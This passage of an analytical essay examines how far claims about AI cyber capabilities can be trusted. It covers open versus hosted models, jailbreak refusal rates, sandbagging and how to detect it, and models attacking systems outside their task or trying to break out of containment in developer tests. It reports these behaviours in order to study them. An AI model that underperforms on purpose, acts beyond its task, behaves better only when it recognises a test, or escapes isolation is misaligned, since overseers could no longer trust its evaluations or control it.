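The objection is weaker when "no ceiling" is only a temporary planning assumption. OpenAI planned as if each new model could reach High, then tested the models and reported that the GPT-5.6 series fell short of the next level. The assumption determined what OpenAI prepared for, and the tests could still show that a particular model was less dangerous. Many precautions are also worth having whatever the limit on AI capabilities, because they work against human intruders too.

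A claim of inability can be just as hard to refute. The top level on Mayoral-Vilches's scale requires a system to handle all security tasks in all conditions without human intervention, and he counts any chance for a person to veto an action as intervention. An agent could break into hospitals unaided for a year without reaching that level. His statement that full autonomy remains "aspirational" may therefore be true without meaning that hospitals are safe from autonomous attacks.

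A conditional ceiling answers the objection better than either extreme because it is clear which result would refute it. It also lets defenders rank threats. If agents have failed at an attack under generous conditions, defenders can give it lower priority and less money until the next test. Most hospitals can't run such tests, but they can ask whoever makes a claim to state its conditions, and disregard the claim if there are none.

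### Open weights, hosted models and misaligned agents

How much an assessor can rely on a conditional ceiling depends on who is able to change the conditions.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can enforce the conditions. Goemans and colleagues point out that the safety case for such a model requires more foresight, because people can copy and redistribute the model and the developer can't effectively take it offline. The model will still be in circulation when the claim expires, so the initial test should include fine-tuning and much larger budgets than today's attackers normally use, to allow for cheaper computing and better scaffolds later. Defenders can also use closed models to plan ahead. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so an attack that has just become possible with the best closed model may be available without safeguards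 within the year.

A company that hosts its own model can enforce more of the conditions because it controls the weights, can limit budgets and tools on its service, and can withdraw the model if a new test goes badly. Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw one, though OpenAI's delay of parts of Astra's development shows that a company will sometimes act against such reasons. If a model is already capable, the assessor has to examine its safeguards instead, and repeated attempts make it more likely that one will get past those too. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past that layer, which is why OpenAI adds others.

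An argument that a model cannot do something assumes that the model performed as well as it could in testing. A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, can break this assumption by *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on correct solutions, since a model hiding an ability would then probably show it. They acknowledge that this can fail, for instance if the solutions are poorly suited to the model. In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that any existing model could sandbag, and they considered the problem less relevant when the threat is people misusing a model.

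Developers also test what agents of this kind tend to do. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. A result of zero has the same limits as in a test of ability, and a model might also behave better because it recognises the test. For GPT-6 Cyber, Atom Heart Magazine reports a rate of 0.07 per cent in a similar test without explicit safety instructions. At that rate, there is about an even chance that 1,000 runs would include at least one attack on a system outside the task.

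OpenAI relies mainly on containment while it is still unsure of a model's aims. It now thinks developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. The claim that a model cannot escape is another inability argument. It applies to one model in one environment, so a stronger model requires a new test.
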